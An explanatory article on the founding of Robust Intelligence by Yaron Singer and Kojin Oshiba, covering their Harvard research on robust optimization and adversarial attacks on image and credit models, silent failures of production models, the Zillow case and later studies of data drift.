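# The founding of Robust Intelligence: from Harvard research on robust machine learning to a company, 2019 to 2022

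## Who founded Robust Intelligence, and how did it come about?

Yaron Singer, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Kojin Oshiba, a former student of his, started the American software company Robust Intelligence in 2019. Its products were designed to find errors in businesses' machine-learning models and block those errors before they did damage. The networking company Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024.

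### Some terms

A trained model is a program whose rule comes from past examples rather than from a programmer. Singer used the example of an email spam filter in *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 Harvard Magazine article. Engineers train the filter on many old messages, and it uses the patterns in them to compute the probability that each new message is junk.

A trained model is in production when an organization uses it to make decisions on live data. An insurer can spend months testing a model on records of past policyholders, where errors don't affect anyone's premium. The model is in production once the insurer uses it to estimate how likely an applicant is to fall ill next year and sets the premium from that estimate.

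An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gives a wrong answer. *AI and adversarial attacks*, a January 2019 Harvard Magazine article on Singer's research, gave the hypothetical example of a credit score. The scoring system in effect draws a line between better and worse applicants, so someone just below the line can raise their score sharply by slightly changing one figure, such as their ratio of debt to total credit. The article also described a real demonstration, in which Samuel Finlayson, Andrew Beam and Isaac Kohane added carefully engineered noise, invisible to the eye, to a medical image that a model had correctly classified as benign. The model then classified the image as malignant with 100 percent confidence.

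Data drift, which can happen without an attacker, is a change over time in the data a model receives, compared with its training data. Singer's favoured example was Zillow, the American property company, which shut its home-buying business in late 2021 after its pricing model went badly wrong. In *The man who's restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, an interview published a couple of months later by the Israeli business paper Calcalist, Singer said the model had relied on data from before Covid-19 to price houses during the pandemic. He was also promoting a product that he said could have caught the fault in advance, so his example is useful for illustrating drift but is weaker evidence of what went wrong at Zillow.

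Predictive AI outputs a score, a class or a forecast, such as a spam filter's estimate that a message is 97 percent likely to be junk. Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to a prompt, as a chatbot does when it writes a reply. Robust Intelligence worked on predictive AI until 2023.

### Singer, from Berkeley to Harvard

Singer studied mathematics and computer science at Tel Aviv University and moved to Berkeley in 2007 for a doctorate on algorithms that work with limited information. He wanted to try his algorithms on real data. "As an academic, nobody would talk to me, and I needed data," he told the writer Lacy Warner, whose profile of Robust Intelligence appeared on the website of Sequoia Capital, the company's main investor. So he took a break from the doctorate to start Bidwave, a company that would run his algorithm and collect its own data.

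According to Warner in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, Bidwave calculated how much to pay people for posting advertisements on social media, while the Calcalist interview describes it as a technology for finding influencers. These were probably parts of the same product, since a fair payment depends on how many other people each user can influence. Singer worked on Bidwave for a year, passed up what he describes as a chance to sell to Facebook, and went back to finish his doctorate.

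Singer came away from Bidwave worried because the system ran but its answers kept coming out wrong. He explains why with the example of a route planner such as Google Maps. A machine-learning model first predicts how long each stretch of road will take, and an algorithm then adds up those times and picks the fastest route. The times are only predictions, "but the algorithm treats that as the truth", he told Warner, and predictions are never exact.

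Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes and the model predicts 30, while the back road takes 35 and the model predicts 27. The algorithm correctly picks the smaller prediction and sends the driver down the back road, which takes five minutes longer. With two routes this is just bad luck, but a city has thousands, and a search for the smallest predicted time will tend to pick routes whose times the model has underestimated. The errors therefore don't simply average out, and the search can make them worse.

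Singer may not have learned this from the route planner. Calcalist's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021) dates his first startup to 2011, the year he joined Google, and places the discovery at Google, where he was working on ways to train models faster. In this account, he learned that incorrect or misleading data can easily send an AI system out of control, which is a problem with a model's input rather than its output, as in the route planner. The two problems are related, and Singer may well have met both. But the product his company later built, software that checks data before a model receives it, follows more directly from the Google version.

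Singer worked at Google for two years. He was drawn there by a 2007 talk at Berkeley in which Peter Norvig, then Google's head of research, argued that simple algorithms could solve most of AI's seemingly complex problems. Singer told Calcalist that his machine-learning team had four people. In 2013 he joined the Harvard faculty, where his subject became the general form of the Bidwave problem. *Yaron Singer granted tenure*, from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), describes that subject as "the power and limitations of algorithms whose input is learned from data".

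Singer is usually said to have won tenure before starting the company. Warner writes that he won it early and, with that goal behind him, wanted to see his research put to use. Calcalist dates the tenure to 2018, which is probably wrong. In February of that year, *Yaron Singer named Sloan Research Fellow* (2018), from Theory of Computation at Harvard, still listed him as an assistant professor. In January 2019 Harvard Magazine listed him as an associate professor, a rank that normally comes without tenure at Harvard. The magazine's 2025 article says he was approved as a full, tenured professor in 2020, and the notice from Harvard SEAS treats the promotion and tenure as one decision. 2018 may be the year he was promoted to associate professor, but that is a guess.

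If Singer received tenure in 2020, the company is some months older than his tenure. He may have felt fairly sure of the outcome by the summer of 2019, but he did not yet hold the lifetime post he is said to have left. By the time the company announced itself in 2020, the order no longer mattered, and he could tell Forbes, "I have climbed the mountain of tenure at Harvard", a remark that Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m* repeats.

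### Oshiba, and a yes without details

Oshiba grew up mostly in Tokyo and entered Harvard in 2014, where he first studied social philosophy. According to Weekly BCN (2023), a Japanese trade paper, a meeting with the economist Yusuke Narita persuaded him that changing society takes data more than theory, and he graduated in computer science and statistics. While still a student, he helped open the Japanese branch of an AI consulting firm. The firm was evidently QuantCo, where he worked as a machine-learning engineer. Robust Intelligence names QuantCo as his earlier employer in *We instill integrity in AI-based decision making*, its account of itself.

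Oshiba met Singer in a graduate seminar that he had special permission to attend as an undergraduate. He caught Singer's attention by leading a workshop on TensorFlow, Google's free software library for machine learning, and the two began writing papers together on the robustness of models. Oshiba remembers being treated as a partner. At the end of a semester, Singer called him into his office and asked if he wanted to start a company. "Before asking any details," Oshiba told Warner, "I said, yes." They decided what the company would do only after that.

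The decision seems slower in Weekly BCN's account. Oshiba had meant to become a researcher. Around 2018, when most people thought of AI as a magic box, his work on its weaknesses convinced him that businesses would one day have to face its risks. Long discussions with Singer strengthened his feeling that the technology had to leave the laboratory, and he changed his plans just before graduating. The two accounts can both be true if he and Singer had already settled on the subject but not the product, which seems likely because both had been publishing on that subject.

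Sources also differ on his graduation year. Harvard Magazine lists him in the class of 2018, while Weekly BCN says he took his degree in 2019. Harvard students usually keep the class year they entered with, which is 2018 for a student who entered in 2014. A student who took time out to open an office in Japan could easily finish a year late, so 2019 is the better date for the degree. It also fits the account that he changed his plans just before graduating.

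### The founding and the first money

Singer told Calcalist that the company began in California in the summer of 2019 and that his family moved from the East Coast to the West Coast. Two other sources suggest that it may have started elsewhere. Seedtable's *Yaron Singer*, an entry in a company database, lists the firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is. Warner writes that Singer travelled to San Francisco to meet investors near the end of 2019, which would be odd if he were already running a company there. A start in Cambridge followed by a move west would explain all of this, though no source describes that sequence.

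Singer took leave from Harvard rather than resigning. Calcalist describes the leave as unpaid, while Global Venturing calls it a sabbatical, which is ordinarily paid. Theory of Computation at Harvard's *Prof. Yaron Singer* lists him on the faculty from 2013 to 2022 and "on leave to build Robust Intelligence". He therefore had a professorship to return to for about the first three years that he ran the company as chief executive.

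One of the investors Singer met was Bill Coughran, a partner at Sequoia who had been a vice president of engineering at Google. As Singer had hoped, Coughran needed little persuading that AI would spread and that it was vulnerable, and he became the first investor. Sequoia Capital's *Robust Intelligence* also dates the partnership to 2019. The warmer details of the meeting come from Singer's account on Sequoia's website, and both Singer and Sequoia had reason to portray it favorably.

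Sequoia led both a $3 million seed round before the pandemic and an $11 million Series A in March 2020, according to Calcalist. A seed round is a startup's first sizeable sale of shares to investors, usually to pay for a first version of the product, and a Series A is the larger sale that follows. Global Venturing reports the two rounds as a single sum of $14 million and adds two smaller backers, Engineering Capital and Harpoon Ventures. The company was lucky to close the Series A when it did, because Covid-19 shut offices across the United States that month and the company had not yet sold anything, if Warner is right that its first sale came that September.

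### Two founders or four?

Most accounts, including the company's own page, Warner and Harvard Magazine, name only Singer and Oshiba as founders. These sources are not independent. Warner wrote for the investor's site, and Olivia Farrar, who wrote the magazine article, had worked at the company in 2021 and 2022.

Seedtable and Employbl's *Robust Intelligence* both list four founders, including Eric Balkanski and Alexander Rilee. Company databases like these often copy one another, so their agreement adds little evidence. But Balkanski's Columbia Engineering faculty page, *Eric Balkanski*, also lists him as "Co-founder, Robust Intelligence, 2019-2020". He wrote his doctorate at Harvard under Singer and became an assistant professor at Columbia in 2020, which explains the short stay.

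There is less evidence that Rilee was a founder. Zonebourse's *Alexander Rilee*, an entry on a French financial site, lists a Harvard degree, five years at the data company Palantir, and the title of founder at Robust Intelligence from 2019 to 2021. Press coverage in 2020 offers some support, since it mentioned a former doctoral advisee of Singer's and two former students. Balkanski fits the first description and Oshiba is one of the two former students, so Rilee, who has a Harvard degree, could be the other.

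Four people probably started the company, and two of them had left by 2021. The shorter list of founders would then include only those who stayed. Balkanski's omission matters for more than credit because he had trained as a researcher in Singer's group. His presence ties the young company more closely to the Harvard work than the story of a professor and a gifted undergraduate does.

The two who stayed, Yaron Singer and Kojin Oshiba, went to Cisco with the company. Constellation Research's *Yaron Singer* lists Singer as vice president of AI and security there. The Org's *Kojin Oshiba* lists Oshiba as director of engineering for AI, but Gold House's *Kojin Oshiba* describes a broader role, leading Cisco's "AI organization."

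## What had the Harvard research shown?

Before 2019, Singer's group had proved a limit on how well anyone can make decisions from sampled data, designed a way to train models for the worst of several conditions, and tried it on loan applications. Balkanski worked on the proof, and Oshiba on the loan study.

### Good predictions, bad decisions

Singer's route planner went wrong at the step from prediction to decision. In the abstract of an undated talk at Microsoft Research, *Some Limitations and Possibilities Toward Data-Driven Optimization*, Singer asked more generally whether guarantees on predictions carry over to the decisions based on them. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) proved that such guarantees don't carry over for one common kind of problem.

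Suppose an advertiser can pay k of n social media users to pass on a message. The advertiser doesn't know who reaches whom, but has accurate records of past campaigns, each listing the users paid and the number of people reached. A person reached by two users counts once. Mathematicians call a function that counts this way a coverage function.

An advertiser who could look up the reach of any campaign could use a simple greedy method to get at least 63 percent of the best possible reach. The theorem shows that an advertiser who has only the records can't count on anything close to that, even though an algorithm can learn from a reasonable number of them to predict the reach of nearly all similar campaigns to within a small error. For coverage functions of polynomial size (the number of people to reach grows no faster than some power of n), no algorithm that sees polynomially many samples,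 from any distribution, can guarantee a share of the best value better than 2^(−Ω(√log n)). If the constant hidden by the Ω were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, the guaranteed share would be at most 1/16 with 65,536 users and 1/32 with about 33 million, and it keeps falling towards zero as n grows.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the information goes missing. Take ten groups of 1,000 users, and let the advertiser pay 1,000 users in total. In nine of the groups, all members reach the same 100 people. In the tenth, each member reaches a different 100, so paying that whole group reaches 100,000 people. A small past campaign with at most one user from each group reaches 100 people per user, whichever group is the good one. A large past campaign includes many users from outside the ten groups, who between them reach everybody, so its total gives nothing away either. An advertiser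 who can't tell the groups apart might pay 100 users from each and reach 10,900 people, about 11 percent of the best result. (Here a record with two users from the same group would expose the difference. The real construction makes good and bad groups match on small overlaps too.)

None of the records in this story is wrong, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because the proof puts no limit on computing time.

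This theorem is probably what Singer meant when he told Calcalist that he had wanted to prove mathematically that "there are things in AI which just don't work". He named no paper, but the theorem fits the remark better than anything else in the group's work. It is much narrower than the remark, though, because it concerns choosing the best option from sampled data and does not address whether a spam filter can sort messages. Singer also described the subject as computational complexity, while the obstacle in the theorem is missing information. He recalled that academics resisted his claims at first. If so, theorists had accepted them by 2017, when Balkanski and colleagues published the result at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science.

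The theorem is also a worst-case result, about functions built to be hard to optimize from samples. Balkanski and colleagues showed that samples are enough for some simpler problems, such as those where each user adds a fixed amount regardless of who else takes part, provided the samples include each user independently and often enough. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) later traced the impossibility to samples that carry no information about the function's structure. Richer samples, such as a list of the people a campaign reached rather than only their number, can make optimization possible under some assumptions.

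### Training for the worst condition

Ordinary training aims for a good average result over a set of possible conditions, while robust optimization aims to make the worst result as good as possible. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017), by Chen, Lucier and colleagues including Singer, showed how to do robust optimization using ordinary training as a building block.

Let x be a solution, such as a trained neural network, and let there be m conditions, such as different kinds of damage to an image. Write Lᵢ(x) for the loss of x under condition i, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The goal is to reach the value

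τ = min over x of max over i of Lᵢ(x),

the smallest worst-case loss that any single solution achieves. Standard training software can't aim at this directly, since it minimizes averages. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the software as an "oracle". Someone gives it a weight for each condition, and it returns a solution whose weighted average loss is at most α times the lowest possible. A perfect oracle has α = 1. The algorithm then runs as follows:

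1. Give all m conditions equal weight.
2. Train a model on the weighted mix of conditions, and keep it.
3. Add up the losses of all the models so far under each condition, and set the condition's weight in proportion to exp(η × its total). The number η controls how sharply the weights react. Conditions on which the models have done badly gain weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T models.
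5. For each use, pick one of the T models at random, all with equal chance.

With η = √(log m / 2T), the expected loss under the worst condition is at most

ατ + √(2 log m / T).

The proof treats the procedure as a game between a trainer and an opponent who sets the weights. In every round the oracle keeps the weighted loss at or below ατ, because a solution's average loss over conditions can't exceed its worst-case loss. Over T rounds, the opponent's standard rule for setting weights does nearly as well as putting all the weight on the worst condition from the start. The second term in the bound covers the shortfall, and it shrinks as T grows.

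In an example with two models and two conditions, model A has a loss of 0.1 under condition 1 and 0.9 under condition 2, and model B has the reverse, so each has a worst case of 0.9. The models tie when the conditions have equal weight, and the oracle might return A. Condition 2 then has the higher total loss and gains weight, so the oracle returns B. Both totals are now 1.0, and the cycle starts again. After any even number of rounds, half the models returned are A and half are B, so a model picked from them at random has an expected loss of 0.5 under either condition. This is lower than τ, the best worst-case loss a single model can achieve, which is 0.9 here.

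The 0.5 is an expected loss, so a user who draws the wrong model still has a loss of 0.9. Finding a single solution that does as well as the mix is computationally intractable in general. For most prediction tasks, one can instead run all T models and average their predictions. The same bound holds for the average if the loss function is convex in the prediction, as the usual loss functions are.

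Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 55,000 training images. They used four sets of corruptions, each with four conditions. In the background set, for example, the digits appeared on white, light grey, a gradient and a checkerboard. The table gives the loss under the worst condition after 50 rounds, averaged over the separate networks. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3, and confident wrong answers produce a much higher loss.

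| Training method | Backgrounds | Shrinking | Pixel noise | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single corruption | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| One corruption at a time, in turn | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| All corruptions, fixed equal weights | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Reweighting, one corruption per image | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Reweighting, every corruption of each image | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

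Most of the improvement over the crudest methods comes from training a network on all the corruptions together. Comparing the third and fourth rows is the fairest test of the reweighting, since the training is otherwise the same. Reweighting cut the worst loss from 2.06 to 1.38 on backgrounds, but only from 1.30 to 1.29 on pixel noise. Averaging the predictions of the 50 networks in the last row cut it much further, to 0.34 on backgrounds and 0.19 on pixel noise. The table compares separate networks, so I wouldn't credit the reweighting with all of that drop.

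They also applied it to the advertiser's problem, this time with ten known versions of who influences whom among 7,115 Wikipedia users. The sets of ten users it chose reached 94 people on average under the worst version, compared with 83 for the best alternative.

### Hiding which model is in use

Choosing at random between models can also defend against attacks. In early 2019 Harvard Magazine described Singer's idea of keeping several classifiers, each with a different boundary between classes. An attacker who doesn't know which one will classify the input is less likely to fool it.

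In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) called this "a reasonable defense strategy" and then worked out how to beat it. Their attacker also chooses at random, in this case among several patterns of noise. They found the patterns with the same kind of reweighting that Chen and colleagues used, but with the roles reversed. Classifiers that resist the noise gain weight, and the next pattern is aimed mainly at them.

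They tested the randomized attack on five well-known image networks, using 100 photographs that all five had classified correctly. Even the best noise designed against a single network left at least one of the five with 99 percent accuracy. The randomized attack reduced every network's accuracy to 24.2 percent or less, with changes too small to see. It assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of all five networks, so the defence is much stronger when the attacker doesn't know the set of models than when the attacker knows the set but not which model is in use.

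### The loan study

*Robust Classification of Financial Risk* (2018), a workshop paper by Sarkar, Giebisch and colleagues, including Oshiba and Singer, extended these ideas from images to lending. It used 421,095 applications made in 2015 to LendingClub, an American online lender that graded each applicant from A to G. Grade A meant an interest rate of roughly 5 to 8 percent, and grade G meant 25 to 29 percent. Moving one grade could change the rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, so applicants had a reason to misstate their figures slightly.

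LendingClub's model was secret, so Sarkar and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate it from 50 features of each application. The network gave the right grade 94.46 percent of the time on test data. They attacked it in five ways. Three came from earlier research and used the network's gradients, which show how the output responds to each input. The other two imitated an applicant who can't see the gradients and changes only the one or two figures that matter most. The one-figure version altered the ratio of loan to income, which an applicant could do by rounding their income.

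Changing features by an average of 1.3 percent was enough to make the network misclassify 95 percent of cases. As a defence, the group ran Chen and colleagues' algorithm for ten rounds over the five attacks and the unaltered data. Accuracy under the worst of these six conditions rose from 50 to 70 percent.

The attack result doesn't show that 95 percent of applicants could have gotten a cheaper loan by misreporting their information. The network was a stand-in for LendingClub's real system, which may have had different weaknesses. The attacks could alter any of 44 numerical features, including the FICO credit score, which applicants can't simply retype because it comes from outside the application. The 95 percent also counts any wrong grade, including a worse one. "Misclassify" is less clear here than in image recognition, where a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. An applicant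 just short of a B whose income really is a little higher may deserve the B. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledged part of this and asked for more work on which features people can change and what they lose by misreporting them.

The defence result is empirical, and the theorem adds almost no support. With m = 6 and T = 10, the extra term √(2 log m / T) is about 0.6, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 358 rounds. Nobody knows α for a neural network. The 20-point gain comes from one dataset and one network, though it may well be real. The improved model still got 30 percent of cases wrong under its worst condition.

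### What later work found

Later researchers questioned the idea of a "small" change. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) pointed out that changes to an image are judged by whether a person can see them, a test that means little for a table of figures. A fraudster cares what a change from $200 to $2,000 costs and earns, not whether it looks small, so they measure attacks by cost and gain. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) add that methods designed for images often produce impossible records, such as one that belongs to two mutually exclusive categories. Their testing tool gives such records less weight, though they tried it on network intrusions and not on credit.

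Attacks that obey the data's constraints can still do great damage. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked nine models on LendingClub data while respecting nine constraints on the features. Before the attack, the models correctly identified 60 to 70 percent of the cases in the class under test. Afterwards, eight of them identified between 0 and 28 percent, and the ninth, STG, identified 52.6 percent. These results assume a strong attacker, with access to the model's internals where the method needs it.

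The damage looks milder when the attacker can change only what an applicant controls. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) used nearly 400,000 LendingClub loans to predict default, and allowed changes only to income, debt ratio, credit-card balance and use, loan purpose and postcode. The main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random good loan above a random bad one. For the neural network, it fell from 0.901 to about 0.87. The drop was probably small partly because the model also used the interest rate LendingClub had already set, which the attacker couldn't change. But AUC doesn't capture all of the harm. The paper's transformer, a different type of network, caught 76 percent of defaults on clean data and only about 50 percent under the most damaging attack.

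Text inputs can be attacked as well as numerical ones. In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, Schwab and Kriebel (2026) found that slightly rewording a borrower's loan description, without changing its meaning, could substantially alter a model's output.

Later results broadly support training on attacked data as a defence, but they also show that success must be measured carefully. Djilani and colleagues report that STG scored 81.5 percent after such training, compared with 66 percent on clean data without it. Their measure covers only one of the two classes, so a model can raise its score just by assigning more cases to that class. Similarly, when Niewzwaag and colleagues trained their neural network on one gradient attack, its AUC under that attack rose to 0.952, above its score on clean data, partly because the attack shifts the figures in a fixed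 way that the network learns to recognize. Against random corruption of the same features, the training made no real difference (0.852, compared with 0.855 without it).

Training on a mixture of attacks gave less striking but more even results: 0.912 against the gradient attack and 0.867 against random corruption. The method was close to what Chen and colleagues had proposed in 2017, except that Niewzwaag and colleagues kept the mixture fixed instead of shifting weight towards the attacks that did the most harm.

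## What did the founders mean by models that fail silently, and were they right?

Much of the Harvard research dealt with attackers, but Singer and Oshiba based their pitch to businesses on the more ordinary risk that a model in production could give wrong answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

Looking back after the sale to Cisco, Warner said they had started from three assumptions: the use of AI would keep growing exponentially, it couldn't grow responsibly unless someone found a way to secure it, and a multibillion-dollar market for AI security would therefore develop. The third doesn't quite follow from the other two, because a company can need protection and still not buy it, especially if it doesn't know that its models are failing. The silent-failure argument was a reason to think that many companies didn't know.

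### A wrong answer and no alert

Oshiba argued in an undated post on the Robust Intelligence website that a model that receives garbage won't necessarily crash. It may do terribly on one part of the data, or on data that has changed drastically, and its engineers will "not by default see any error logs or PagerDuty alerts" (PagerDuty contacts the engineer on call). The harm shows up later in the business figures, as in Oshiba's example of a company that finds out a month later that it is losing more customers than ever.

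Models can fail silently because a predictive model is a calculation. A simple insurance model might multiply an applicant's age by one number and their blood pressure by another, then add the results. The computer can do this with an age of 1,985 as easily as with an age of 36, so it doesn't stop. A payroll program with the wrong tax rate also runs without an error message, but its programmers can work out the correct pay and compare, whereas nobody can look up whether an insurance applicant will fall ill next year.

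The founders may not have put it this way in 2019, since their clearest written statements date from about 2021. Robust Intelligence's *Is your AI model ready for production?*, which makes part of the same case, is dated 3 May 2021, and another of the company's posts cites research presented at a conference that month. The idea is older and wasn't the founders' own. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) had already said that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", and the textbook chapter *Robust AI* now draws the same contrast with ordinary software.

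### The company's three kinds of failure

The Robust Intelligence post that cites the conference research sorts failures into invalid inputs, poor results for subgroups, and sharp changes in output after small changes in input.

Invalid inputs include an age of 100,000, or a payment converted from dollars to yen. The company's engineers also tried changing a number into text, so that 123 became "123", which can easily happen when one program passes data to another. They report that the change made no difference to predictions from the software library scikit-learn, but altered those from LightGBM, XGBoost, TensorFlow and PyTorch.

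A model can have good average accuracy and still do poorly on a subgroup. Suppose a fraud model is right about 98 percent of payments from iPhones and 68 percent of those from Android phones. If 90 percent of payments come from iPhones, its overall accuracy is 95 percent, and a team that looks only at that figure will be satisfied.

For the last kind of failure, the engineers looked for the smallest change to one input that moves a model's score the most. They found that even in common types of model, the score could jump suddenly when an input took an unexpected value. Attackers can exploit such jumps, as the group's loan study had shown, but the jumps also cause trouble when nobody is attacking. In the announcement of its 2021 funding round, Robust Intelligence described fraud models whose results changed entirely depending on whether one text entry had a capital letter, which varied between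 the sources of the data. The models probably treated the two versions as unrelated categories, as many models do with "Visa" and "visa". This example fits the first kind of failure about as well as the last, so the three kinds overlap.

### Which checks catch which faults

Oshiba lists data drift as a failure, but it is not a separate category among the three kinds. Data drift matters for judging the company's AI firewall, software placed around a model in production to flag, correct or block bad inputs. How much a firewall can catch depends on the type of fault.

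Singer gave Calcalist the example of an insurance form on which someone enters a year of birth, 1985, instead of an age, 36. A simple range check that rejects ages above 120 or so would catch this error. It would miss a two-digit year, because 85 is a possible age.

Now take the time that houses spend on the market, another of Singer's examples. If it rises from one week to three, every individual value is still plausible and passes a range check. The fault is visible only in the whole collection of values, so the software has to compare recent data with the training data. One standard method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(t) be the share of houses that sell within t days. The test measures the largest gap between the old and new shares:

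D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|

Suppose half the houses in the training data sold within a week but only 20 percent of recent ones did, and the gap is no larger for any other length of time. Then D is 0.30. With 100 houses in each sample, chance produces a gap above about 0.19 only 5 percent of the time, so the test flags the shift. With 20 houses in each, the threshold rises to about 0.43, and the test misses the same shift.

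Finally, suppose the houses for sale are the same mix as before, in size, district and time on the market, but buyers now pay 10 percent less for each of them. The model still prices a house at $400,000 when it will sell for $360,000. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, a radiology article, calls this kind of change *concept drift* and distinguishes it from a change in the inputs. Both of the earlier checks miss it because the inputs have the same distribution as before, and so does anything calculated from them, including the model's predictions. A larger sample wouldn't help. To detect the change, someone has to compare the predictions with actual sale prices, which arrive later.

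### Could the firewall have caught Zillow's failure?

Zillow used a model to price houses that it bought, renovated and resold. Singer told Calcalist that houses stayed on the market longer during the pandemic and the model didn't pick this up. "Our firewall could have detected the failure in advance," he said, explaining that the software can check whether a statistical distribution makes sense.

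That fits the first months of the pandemic at best. According to Fortune (2022), Zillow prepared for a slump that never came. A historic boom began in the summer of 2020, and by spring 2021 the algorithm was struggling to predict prices in an overheated market. Houses usually sell faster in a boom. This doesn't refute Singer's claim, since a distribution test flags a change in either direction. *Price Prediction Turns Perilous*, a news item on the closure, also supports part of his explanation, that the model had learned from historical data and couldn't predict the pandemic's price swings.

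But according to the same item, the algorithm had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, to allow for renovation and relisting. Although an input check can show that today's market is unlike the training data, it can't show how far the model's forecast is from the price a house will fetch in six months.

Zillow's managers also made the losses much worse. *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* (Gudigantala and Mehrotra, 2024), a teaching case based on company filings and press reports, describes a target of $20 billion in yearly revenue, which required about 15,000 purchases a quarter. To speed up buying, Zillow launched "Project Ketchup" in early 2021. The company stopped its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's estimates, asked them not to question those estimates, and sometimes bid many thousands of dollars more than the algorithm's price. It bought 9,680 houses in the third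 quarter and sold 3,032. Its rivals faced the same market without comparable losses, which is good evidence that the pricing model wasn't the whole problem.

The failure was not silent to everyone, either. The Real Deal (2021), a property news site, said that many people had been pointing out for months that Zillow didn't have a good grasp of pricing.

A firewall would probably have flagged the 2021 data as unusual, but Zillow could have seen that without software. Zillow had also just told its own experts to stop arguing with the algorithm, so it might have ignored the alert. Singer's claim is plausible if it means only that the firewall could have detected a shift in the data. He gave Calcalist no test on Zillow's data to support a stronger claim.

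### Evidence from outside the company

To show that the problem was common, the company claimed in its post on the three kinds of failure that over 80 percent of Google's machine-learning teams neglected to test their data and models. The source is *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues based on structured interviews with 36 teams about 28 recommended tests. The paper instead reports that "none of these tests was implemented by more than 80% of teams".

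The company got the paper's figure backwards. The figure means that each test was missing at 8 or more of the 36 teams, while the company's version would mean 29 or more. Breck and colleagues also report that at least half the teams had done most of the tests in some form, even if only by hand.

Their interviews still support the founders' general point. One team discovered that the thousand-line file creating its model's inputs had no tests at all. Another realized that it could not tell if its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country. A check that a model's inputs are computed the same way in training and in production was among the least common tests, although Breck and colleagues found that mismatches had caused problems for many teams. Google had a strong testing culture, so other companies may well have been worse.

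In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) asked about failures more directly. They interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who build AI for areas such as health, farming and lending. Of these, 92 percent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes growing harm further along. The warning signs were poor, and some cascades took two or three years to appear. One model for detecting eye disease was trained on clean images and failed in use because of small specks of dust.

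The 92 percent is a share of people, not models, so an engineer with ten good projects and one bad one counts the same as one whose every project failed. The researchers found participants partly through their own contacts, and many participants worked where good data are scarce. One of their cases also shows a limit of the company's approach. A model that predicted where poachers would strike went wrong because its data left out most of the attacks. Software that compares live data with training data can't find a fault that is in both, and it was the patrollers who objected to the predictions.

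Rabanser and colleagues measured how well distribution tests detect shifts in data. They altered two standard sets of images in known ways, for example by adding noise, rotating pictures or removing some of one class, and then tried several detection methods. The best method ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the probabilities that an image classifier produced. The table gives the share of shifts it detected.

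| Size of shift | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Large shifts are easy to find, but the method missed nearly half of the small ones even with 10,000 images. The shifts were artificial changes to pictures, so the percentages won't carry over to a bank or an insurer, though small shifts will probably be harder to find there too.

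Models can also get worse without abrupt changes in the data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 datasets chosen for their lack of abrupt changes, covering weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained each model on one year of data and measured its error at random later dates. Quality declined over time in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

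Some models, however, stayed accurate while their data drifted. In one case, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't explain model failures and shouldn't be the only trigger for retraining. The study supports the founders' worry about models in production but weakens the case for checking inputs as the remedy. But it doesn't show that the declines would have gone unnoticed. The weather and share-price models made next-day forecasts, which a team could have checked the day after.

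### Undetected failures in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence mostly concerns generative AI. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 incidents that can be checked in public sources such as court documents and regulatory filings. She counted 53 percent as silent, meaning that they were discovered only weeks or months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Bajaj is an independent researcher who selected the incidents herself, and she treats one of her six categories of failure as silent by definition, which may raise the share. One of her leading examples is the Horizon system, whose false accounts led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 British sub-postmasters. Horizon was conventional accounting software, so it is better evidence that silent failure is common than that it is peculiar to AI.

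Leading AI companies also miss failures. Anthropic's models gave degraded answers for a time in 2025, and the company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation in his blog post *Anthropic*: "The evaluations we ran simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting." The evaluations missed it partly because the model often recovered well from isolated mistakes.

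Something similar happened the next spring, when users complained for a month about Anthropic's coding tool and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. The model itself hadn't changed. In both years, users noticed that something was wrong, much like the customers Oshiba imagines leaving.

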